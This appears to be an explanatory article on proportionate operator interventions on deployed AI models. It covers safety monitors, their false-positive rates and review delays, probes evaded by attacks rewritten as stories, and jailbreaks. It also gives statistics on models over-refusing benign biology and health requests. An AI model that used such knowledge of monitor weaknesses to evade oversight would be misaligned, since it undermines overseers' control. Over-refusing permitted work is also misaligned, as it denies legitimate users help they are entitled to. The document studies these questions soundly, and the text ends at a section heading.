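# Proportionality in control interventions on deployed AI systems

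## What makes an intervention proportionate

An operator's intervention on a deployed AI system is proportionate if it is strong enough to deal with the danger and no more disruptive than necessary. Courts developed the principle of proportionality to judge the limits governments place on people's rights. It matters for AI because one deployed model serves many people at once, most of whom are doing nothing wrong, and nearly every intervention that stops the few who misuse it also burdens the rest.

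Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, could help a researcher develop a treatment. It could also give a would-be weapon maker abilities they could not find anywhere else, as Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The two uses are hard to tell apart because biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash.

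An operator in this position could block a single dangerous answer or ban the account that asked for it. It could send every biology question to a less capable model (a fallback). If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, the operator could check each proposed step and stop some of them, such as an order to a DNA supplier. It could alter the model's internal activity while it runs (activation steering), or remove the dangerous knowledge (unlearning) by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. At the far end of the range, it could switch the model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts this range of interventions by what each one restricts.

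Anthropic chose the fallback and applied it to almost all biology. It said the alternative was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months. In August it narrowed the block, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

Each of these steps is an intervention, meaning a step that changes what a deployed AI system can do, for whom, or whether it runs at all. The collateral cost of an intervention is the loss it causes to legitimate use. With Fable, that meant weaker answers to ordinary health and school questions and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, some sessions that stopped mid-task. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the intervention is in place. Here it would include harm from dangerous requests that get past the block and any harm the weaker model can do with those it receives.

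An intervention is adequate if it brings the residual risk below a level set in advance. An operator who sets the level afterwards can choose one that suits the intervention it already prefers. The level need not be zero, and probably can't be. At Fable's launch, Anthropic wrote that it is likely impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak (a technique that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards), and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly.

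### The dimensions of narrowness

A narrow intervention affects few behaviours, users or hours beyond the harmful ones, and a blunt one affects many. Interventions vary on at least five such scales, though people often speak as if there were only one, running from a blocked answer to a shutdown. An intervention can be narrow on one scale and blunt on another.

Whether an intervention is proportionate depends partly on which behaviours it covers. At launch, Fable's biology block covered most of biology. Yet in Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback of any kind, including from the separate blocks on cybersecurity and on attempts to copy the model's abilities. The safeguards were narrow when measured by sessions, but the biology block was blunt for biologists. An operator can also restrict only some tasks within a field. Under the later safeguards that Anthropic described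 in *Made with Fable 5.1*, users may look for vulnerabilities in software but may not have the model write the code that exploits them.

Interventions also differ in which users they cover. With verified access, the operator loosens safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could then use the system on a subject that stays blocked for the public. An account ban instead removes all access for one person and leaves everyone else unaffected.

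Duration varies independently of both. A total withdrawal can be brief, while a filter on one topic can stay in place for years. Fable 5, for example, became unavailable under US export controls in June 2026 and returned on 1 July, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Severity is how much each affected person loses. A refusal is more severe than a fallback because it leaves them with no answer instead of a weaker one. Reversibility depends on both whether the operator can undo the intervention and whether the people affected can recover what they lost. An operator may be able to restore a model in minutes, for example, but that does not undo the harm to a hospital that went the night without a working system.

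The table places the main interventions on these scales as an operator would typically use them. Most can be wider or narrower in a particular case.

| Intervention | Behaviours covered | Users covered | Duration | Severity for those affected | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one answer | One request | One | Moments | Usually low | User can ask again |
| Fallback for a whole subject | Everything in the subject | All without verified access | Until the operator narrows it | Low for casual users, high for specialists | Easy |
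| Account ban | All | One or a few | Often indefinite | High | Depends on an appeal |
| Action filter on an agent | Chosen kinds of step | Users of the agent | Step by step | Low, unless a task stops halfway | Easy |
| Activation steering | Chosen behaviour, plus side effects | All, or only flagged users | While switched on | Varies | Easy |
| Unlearning | Chosen knowledge, plus side effects | All users of the changed model | As long as that model runs | High for people who need the knowledge | Requires the old weights or retraining |
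| Withdrawal | All | All | Hours to permanent | High | Model can return; users' losses may not |

Because interventions vary on five scales, it is often unclear which of two is milder. Banning ten accounts, for example, differs in kind from weakening biology answers for everyone. Choosing between them requires a rule for comparing burdens, which constitutional law has had for decades.

### The three-limb test

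Galetta (2021) traces the structured form of the proportionality test to a 1958 judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court about pharmacies. Courts across Europe and in Canada now use versions of it. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012) permits limits on rights, subject to proportionality, "only if they are necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect the rights of others. Before applying the test, a court checks that the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right. Keeping people from building biological weapons would easily pass this check, but a block meant mainly to hinder a competitor might not.

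The test has three parts: suitability, necessity and balancing. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied all three in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as Fedesa after the animal-health federation that brought the case. The federation and several drug companies challenged a European directive that banned giving five hormones to farm animals. They argued that the ban failed each part of the test, and the court rejected all three arguments.

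Suitability means that the measure must be able to achieve its aim. The companies argued that nobody could enforce the ban and that it would create a dangerous black market. The Court replied that inspectors had other methods besides testing meat, and that a partial permission would not obviously prevent a black market either. For an AI system, the test is whether the intervention reduces the harm despite determined people's efforts to get round it. A filter that blocks a dangerous question in one wording but not in another does poorly on this test. So does a block on facts that any search engine supplies, which is why Anthropic frames the danger as "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources.

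Necessity requires using the least restrictive means. The companies said that information and advice to consumers would have been enough. The Court held that the Council, the body of member-state governments that passed the directive, was entitled to conclude that labels and leaflets could not protect health and remove trade barriers as the ban did. The duty to choose the least onerous measure applies "when there is a choice between several appropriate measures", so measures that don't work are left out of the comparison. An intervention on an AI system meets this requirement if it does the least collateral harm of the interventions that are adequate.

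On a strict reading, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it is no less effective than the harsher one. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) reproduces a less strict 2013 formulation by Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court, which asks whether a less intrusive measure would have served "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". A threshold for residual risk gives "unacceptably" a definite meaning, since every intervention that brings the risk below the threshold is a real alternative, even if a harsher one would reduce it further. The weakness is that the outcome then depends on where the threshold is set, and if it is set low enough, only a shutdown meets it.

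Whether an intervention is necessary can also change with time. In June, by Anthropic's account, no classifier (a small AI system that detects risky requests) could separate harmless biology from dangerous biology precisely and reliably enough. The Council had similarly argued that any partial permission for hormones would need costly controls that might not work. Once Anthropic had a better classifier in August, the wide block was no longer the least restrictive adequate option. An intervention can therefore stop being necessary within two months even if the danger hasn't changed, which is a reason to attach a review date to any blunt intervention.

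The last step is balancing, because even the mildest measure that works may do too much harm for what it achieves. In Fedesa the Court thought the aims important enough to justify substantial financial losses for some traders. In the Canadian version, as Simon Fraser University summarizes it, the more severe the damage a measure does, the more important its objective must be. Lord Reed added that the importance of the objective counts only to the extent that the measure will contribute to it. An operator should therefore weigh the harm the intervention will prevent against what legitimate users will lose.

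Anthropic justified the June block by balancing its harms against its benefits. It knew the block would frustrate biology users and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. This argument is persuasive up to a point. A large enough catastrophe outweighs any number of annoyed students, but the same reasoning would also justify a shutdown, so interventions against catastrophic risks are limited mostly by the necessity test. The losses also go beyond annoyance. Anthropic also believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good lies in biology and medicine, and if that is right, a long block on biology harms some people's health.

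A measure has to pass every limb. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Oakes test* (2019) explains that, under the Canadian test, an infringement that fails any step is unjustified, though a government may satisfy the necessity step by choosing from a range of reasonable alternatives. Courts differ more over who has to prove what, which can make the same three limbs demanding or lenient. According to the headnote in vLex's *R. v. Oakes*, the 1986 case behind the Canadian test, whoever limits a right must prove, to a very high degree of probability, that the limit is justified. In Fedesa, by contrast, the Court would have struck down the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", because agricultural policy left the legislature wide discretion.

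These rules constrain public authorities. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which Rosanò quotes, limits the Union's own action to what its objectives require, so it would apply to an EU body that ordered a model off the market. A company that restricts its own product owes its customers what their contract promises, but it can choose whether to apply the proportionality test.

### Narrow but costly, cheap but inadequate

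Even the narrowest intervention can be disproportionate. In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered everyone in the country's financial sector to stop dealing with a single Iranian bank, over its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Although the order had only one target, the Supreme Court set it aside by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The majority held that the risk came with international banking in general and that comparable banks posed it equally, so singling out one of them was arbitrary, and the damage to it was out of proportion to anything the order could achieve. The four dissenters thought the choice fell within the Treasury's wide margin of judgement.

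Account bans raise the same worry. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. Five of the case studies concerned researchers using Claude for advanced biology, and the company banned their accounts, as Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the work was legitimate and chose caution because missing a real plot could be so serious. The bans did not affect other users, but a banned researcher who was working on a vaccine would have lost all access to Claude.

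This kind of burden can be heavy for a few users even when the average is small. Fable 5 launched with further safeguards, aimed at people using it to develop competing models, that would make the model less effective. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted by Willison (2026) in *10th June 2026*). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, 30% or more of it would be affected, though they may well send more than average, which would lower the share. The safeguards were also invisible to the customers they affected, who therefore had no chance to respond. In Bank Mellat, six of the nine judges held that the bank should have had that chance before the order took effect.

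The opposite mistake is to favour an intervention because it imposes little burden. A warning under instructions for growing a pathogen would barely inconvenience legitimate users, but it would stop nobody. A more serious example is the safeguard Anthropic used before Fable, which blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from a gene-therapy company. Anthropic's strongest models did better than specialised protein models, without specific training for the task.

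That result is evidence of ability, obtained without anyone carrying out an attack. It suggests that the residual risk under the old filter had grown, but not by how much. If the risk had grown past the acceptable level, the old filter was no longer adequate, and its light restrictions no longer counted in its favour. Even then, the operator could not justify blocking all of biology without showing that no intermediate measure would be adequate.

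### Where the errors fall

Many of these interventions depend on a monitor, a separate system that scores a model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions for signs of harm. A false positive is a harmless item the monitor flags, and a false negative is a harmful item it misses. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, while precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

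A monitor's errors directly affect the necessity and balancing questions, because false positives add to collateral harm and false negatives add to residual risk. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its biology classifier to block a band of very probably benign requests, because a line drawn exactly at the edge of the dangerous material would let more of it through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin, and the August update made it thinner.

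An intervention can disrupt more legitimate work than an operator's count of false positives shows. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on material outside the scope of the block, and that scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use. A toxicologist with an honest question about a venom therefore gets the weaker model's answer, and Anthropic does not count this as a false positive.

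## What a monitor's false-positive rate means at scale

A monitor usually produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold that score must exceed before anything happens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations Gemini already produces as it processes a prompt, so it needs very little extra compute. The probe converts those activations into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of letting Gemini continue its answer.

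Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave each type of error a weight and looked for the lowest weighted total on a set of trial prompts. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted 50, missing an attack 5, and flagging a harmless prompt about security 2. Flagging ordinary prompts had the largest weight because attacks are very rare and the researchers wanted almost never to flag someone who wasn't asking about security. In an earlier version, missing an attack counted 1 instead of 5. The table compares the probe's errors under the two settings.

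| Error | Missed attack counts 5 | Missed attack counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |

The threshold may not explain all of the difference, because the weights also determined which of 100 training runs the researchers kept. Still, the second setting flags about five fewer ordinary prompts per thousand and misses twice as many short attacks. No measurement can settle which setting is better, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is.

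A second monitor can ease the trade-off. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although both figures had wide uncertainty ranges.

Anthropic creates a safety margin by deliberately setting a classifier's threshold low. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than at any earlier launch. It then trained a new classifier in response to a reported jailbreak. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase in false positives.

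### Rare harm and the base rate

Suppose people have 1,000,000 exchanges with a model, 10 of the exchanges are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones. The number of false flags then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | about 1.9% |
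| 0.38% | 9.5 | about 3,800 | about 0.25% |

The base rate of 10 in a million is assumed for this example, but the two percentages are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests and answers flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. These are shares of all traffic, but they are very close to false-positive rates when hardly any of the traffic is harmful.

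In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of harmful items the monitor catches and f its false-positive rate, then

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

With b this small, raising t barely improves precision. Catching all ten harmful exchanges would raise the precision in the first row from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false flag per 100,000 harmless exchanges.

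Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.001%, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a rate that low and still catch most intrusions.

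The assumed base rate can make a monitor look much better or worse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict an agent's misconduct from the early part of its work, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. It requires a precision of at least 70% and a false-negative rate of at most 25%, and none of the tested models met both requirements. A monitor that just met them would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If only 10 in a million exchanges were harmful, about 0.03% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

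Precision improves when a larger share of the traffic a monitor checks is harmful. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, about two thirds of the flags at a 0.05% false-positive rate would be correct. Operators can raise the harmful share by using a low-compute monitor to select exchanges for a more thorough one, but very rare events stay rare even after the first pass. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched its records for cases where a model had reached the open internet. The search selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, under 2% of the total, and found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts selected.

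### When a flag justifies action

Flags may be worth acting on even at a precision of 1.9%, because a mistaken block can do far less harm than a missed attack. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, c the harm done by acting on a harmless item, H the harm done by missing a harmful one, and e the share of H that acting prevents.

If the operator does nothing, the expected loss is pH. If it acts, it pays c when the item is harmless, and it still suffers the part of the harm that the action fails to prevent. The expected loss is then (1 − p)c + p(1 − e)H. Acting is better when (1 − p)c is smaller than peH, which happens when p exceeds

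p* = c / (c + eH).

The reasoning comes from a standard result in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed that it can be rational to act as if something were true when it probably isn't, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If the action prevents all the harm, e is 1, and the threshold becomes the cost of a false positive divided by the combined costs of a false positive and a false negative. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in this form. It equals 50% only when the two errors are equally bad.

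Doctors reason in a similar way about tests and treatments. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is in effect treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* points out that a more effective treatment justifies a lower threshold, so the term e has a medical counterpart too.

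If one wrongly blocked answer is the unit of harm, so that c = 1, and if H = 10,000 and e = 0.95, then p* is 1 / 9,501, or about 0.01%. In both rows of the base-rate table, the average flag's probability of being correct is well above this, so blocking is worthwhile even though more than 98% of the blocks are mistakes.

The threshold p* is lower for gentler actions and higher for harsher ones. If a mistaken fallback to a weaker model is only 0.2 times as bad for a harmless user as a mistaken block, and the fallback prevents the same share of the harm, p* falls about fivefold, to 0.002%. If a mistaken account ban is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, p* rises to about 9.5%, so a flag that is correct 1.9% of the time can justify blocking an answer but not banning the user.

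Precision is an average over all flags, but p* applies to each item. Items that barely cross the monitor's threshold are less likely to be harmful than other flagged items, so an operator considering a lower threshold should look at how many more harmful exchanges the extra flags would catch. With the same costs, going from 500 false flags to 3,800 is worthwhile only if it catches at least 0.35 more harmful exchanges per million. In the example, that means raising the share caught from 95% to about 98.5%.

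### Where the formula breaks down

Nobody knows H for the harms that worry operators most. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate an average, and because p* is almost inversely proportional to H, an error in H throws p* off by about the same factor. If H were 100,000 instead of 10,000, p* would be about 0.001%, which is also the base rate in the example. If H were any higher, blocking every exchange would look worthwhile even without a monitor. The operator should therefore settle H in advance, along with the acceptable level of residual risk.

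The formula also requires p to be a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that scores which only rank items by how suspicious they are are not enough. Many monitors' scores do not meet this requirement. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested models that screen prompts and answers, and found that the smallest average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for answers. Several of the models were 90% to 100% confident in most of their judgements. Those are older models, but a threshold of 0.01% allows only a tiny fraction of that error.

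Some of the mismatch arises because developers often train a classifier on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than it will meet in use. Elkan derived a correction for this. Suppose that half the training examples were harmful, and that the scores were accurate for that mixture. On traffic with 10 harmful exchanges in a million, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.009%. With p* at 0.01%, the operator should block an item that scores 0.99 and let through one that scores 0.9.

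Elkan's correction assumes that harmful items look the same in use as they did in training and have only become rarer, but attackers try to make them look different. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as stories, and the probe missed 42% of the rewritten versions, compared with under 9% of the originals. The attacks didn't take much skill either, since repeating the first kind of attempt worked better than a more elaborate method in which the attacking model learned from its failures.

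Persistence of this kind also lowers e, because a block prevents little harm if the same person gets through on the fifth try. If e fell from 0.95 to 0.095, p* would rise tenfold, so the formula would justify less blocking even as more attacks succeeded. That result is correct for a single block considered alone but is a poor guide to policy, because the operator would do better to improve the monitor or respond to repeated attempts by the same user.

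### Blocking now or reviewing later

Developers can respond to the same monitor's flags in very different ways. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of vetted security partners, it used probes to detect activity ranging from creating computer worms to searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic trusted these users, so it did not block flagged exchanges, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the model's safeguards.

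A monitor that blocks has to run while the user waits, and each false positive denies a user an answer. If the monitor instead queues items for people to read later, most users never notice a false positive, but it takes up the operator's review time. At ten minutes per review, the 500 false flags in the example take 83 hours and the 3,800 take 633. Because reviewers' time is limited, the operator may send them the highest-scoring items until the time runs out, which only requires scores that rank items correctly.

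According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's system for monitoring its own coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, or roughly seven a day, which a review team can manage.

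The figures don't show the monitor's precision. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, so even a count of correct alerts would be weak evidence of how often the monitor is right about ordinary work. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but those may have been the easy cases, since a person had already noticed them. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

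Delay is the main weakness of review. OpenAI's monitor examines an agent's work within 30 minutes after a session ends, and by then the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. In the formula, e is therefore low for quick, irreversible harm and higher for harm that builds up over days. OpenAI said a faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

Human review also intrudes on privacy in a way that an automatic block need not. OpenAI's monitor reads the whole conversation, including the model's written reasoning, but people see only the cases it flags. Employees using a company's internal tools may expect this, but a patient asking a chatbot about a diagnosis probably doesn't expect a stranger to read the conversation because of a false positive.

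Reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention. Axelsson argued that with low precision, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He noted that intruders have long known to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to hearing them go off by mistake. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI misbehaviour, also warns that false alarms can overwhelm human oversight.

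Anthropic deals with this by filtering the flags before anyone reads them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second stage removes false positives and passes on about 50 agent trajectories a week for manual review, which is few enough to read properly. However, any real case the second stage discards never reaches a person.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

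Developers often don't disclose their monitors' false-positive rates. Before launching its Astra model, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that three of Fable's classifiers, including the one for biology, have the lowest false-positive rates, but it doesn't give the rates.

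The companies that publish figures count different things. Anthropic's early fallback figure for Fable 5 was a share of sessions, while Cunningham and colleagues counted single queries. The two measures can differ a hundredfold for the same monitor. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one, and the chance is higher in longer agent sessions. OpenAI mixes units, counting alerts in conversations and the total in trajectories. Counting affected users would give yet another figure, since 500 false flags could fall on 500 people or on a few specialists who trigger the monitor every day.

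It also matters whether a flag rate is a share of all traffic or only of harmless traffic. When 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, the two rates are almost identical. At the 8% base rate of *PreAct-Bench*, a monitor that catches 75% of harmful cases and flags 2.8% of harmless ones flags 8.6% of everything. Most of those flags are correct, so treating 8.6% as the false-positive rate would overstate it about threefold.

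A rate measured on a chosen set of prompts may not hold in live use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Rates can differ much more between test sets on different subjects. At a single threshold, the Gemini probe had a false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts, 6.71% on harmless security questions, and 11.48% on harmless multi-turn security conversations. A security professional would care mostly about the last two rates.

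The size of a claimed improvement also depends on the starting point. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is an 87% cut, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the cut about a third. The 85% fall in Fable's biology fallbacks has no published starting point, so it could mean a drop from 10% of biology questions to 1.5%, or from 80% to 12%.

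False negatives are even harder to measure on live traffic. An operator can estimate precision by reading a sample of flagged items, but it has to search the unflagged ones to find what the monitor missed. In the example, a reviewer picking unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about two million to find one harmful exchange. Operators therefore use planted attacks to estimate what their monitors miss, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those attacks resemble the ones real adversaries will try.

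## What over-refusal tests show, and who bears the cost

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a request it should have answered. It is hard to measure on live traffic because operators rarely learn which refused users had a good reason to ask. Researchers instead give models harmless prompts that look dangerous and count the refusals.

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) was the first test of this kind. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts that rely on double meanings, figures of speech and harmless contexts, along with matching unsafe prompts. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. In an audit reported in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), Meta's Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

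### How the tests work

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of test prompts in *OR-Bench* because writing them by hand is slow. They started from toxic prompts and had a language model rewrite them as harmless ones that still resembled the originals. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 that even strong models tended to refuse. They tested 32 models and added 600 toxic prompts as a control, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

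Testers then have to label each reply as a refusal or an answer. They used to be able to do this by searching for stock phrases. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the bare refusals from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so most current tests use another language model as the judge. These judges can mislabel replies. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models responded to some harmful prompts by pointing the user to support services, and the judge labelled these replies as engagement even though none gave the help requested.

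Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers to check for this. The over-refusal rates measured by the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their measured rates of harmful compliance, meaning harmful answers to harmful prompts, were much less so (r = 0.356). The judges disagreed mainly about replies that gave some help along with a disclaimer. Over-refusal is therefore easier to measure than harmful compliance, at least once everyone accepts that the prompts are harmless.

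XSTest has become too easy for many models. In the same audit, eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) refused fewer than 1% of its safe prompts. Developers can also train on published prompts, which makes later scores less informative. Newer tests cover specialised subjects or go beyond answering typed questions. *AOR-Bench* (2026), for example, uses spoken requests and reports that the audio model Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless ones.

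### Results from 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and collected over 7 million replies. They report over-refusal rates of 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, although their full results include a rate of 0.04% for Mistral-7B. A low rate could mean good judgement or hardly any safeguards. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Across the 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032).

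Biology is a harder test because the same task can be routine or dangerous depending on the molecule involved. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) includes 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe nearly the same protein-design task with different targets. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents (dual-use). Another 15 prompts are open requests to optimise something harmful, which any well-trained model should refuse.

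*RefusalBench* tested 19 models in May 2026, and three of them refused almost none of those 15. Its live results, which include models added later, show nine that refused at least 95%. Those nine refused between 3% and 91% of benign prompts.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% |
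| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination by subtracting the share of benign prompts a model refuses from the share of dangerous prompts it refuses. The score depends heavily on which prompts count as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.92 if only the 15 blatant prompts count, but 0.13 if the dual-use ones are used instead. The first definition seems safer to use, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research and refusing all of them isn't clearly correct. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote.

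*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work with data files. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research. In one, the user wants peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, similar to what antivenom developers would need. Another 46 tasks contain a hidden hazard. For example, the user wants help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

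The test's design partly produces that last result, because the routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous ones deliberately avoided such words. The result still shows that the safeguards respond more to wording than to biology. Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, which acts before the model can examine the file. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

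*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the OR-Bench method to produce 31,920 health prompts and tested 30 models. On the hardest 1,000 or so, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Refusal rates also varied by subject. Gemini 3 Pro refused 21% of the hard prompts about biological or chemical harm and 62% of those about medical misinformation, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74% and 22%, respectively. A patient or doctor could therefore have a question refused by one company's model and answered by another's.

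### Why the rates differ so much

A model's over-refusal rate can differ from one test to another. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of harmless prompts adapted from Wikipedia, 4.22% in XSTest, 11.12% in OR-Bench and 17.08% in a set about demographic groups. Each rate depends on how the researchers chose the prompts, so none is the model's true rate.

The choice of prompts can inflate a refusal rate almost by definition. Zhang and colleagues put a prompt in their hard set only if at least 10 of the 30 models had refused it, so the average refusal rate of those models on the set could hardly be less than a third. The set is useful for comparing models, but GPT-5's 66.8% refusal rate on it is very weak evidence of how often GPT-5 refuses ordinary health questions.

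What counts as harmless is also a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt if at least four of seven moderation models classified it as harmless. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal agent might refuse some of their routine tasks. Anthropic doesn't count a block on virology as a false positive.

The gap between benchmarks and live traffic is even wider. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, while Anthropic's blocking classifiers, as reported earlier, flagged 0.05% of live traffic. These figures may not concern the same safeguards, but they would be compatible even if they did. If one exchange in 2,000 were about protein design, a system that refused all of those and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%. A developer that averages over ordinary prompts could then correctly report a low refusal rate, even though a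 protein designer would find the model almost useless.

### Can a model refuse less without becoming less safe?

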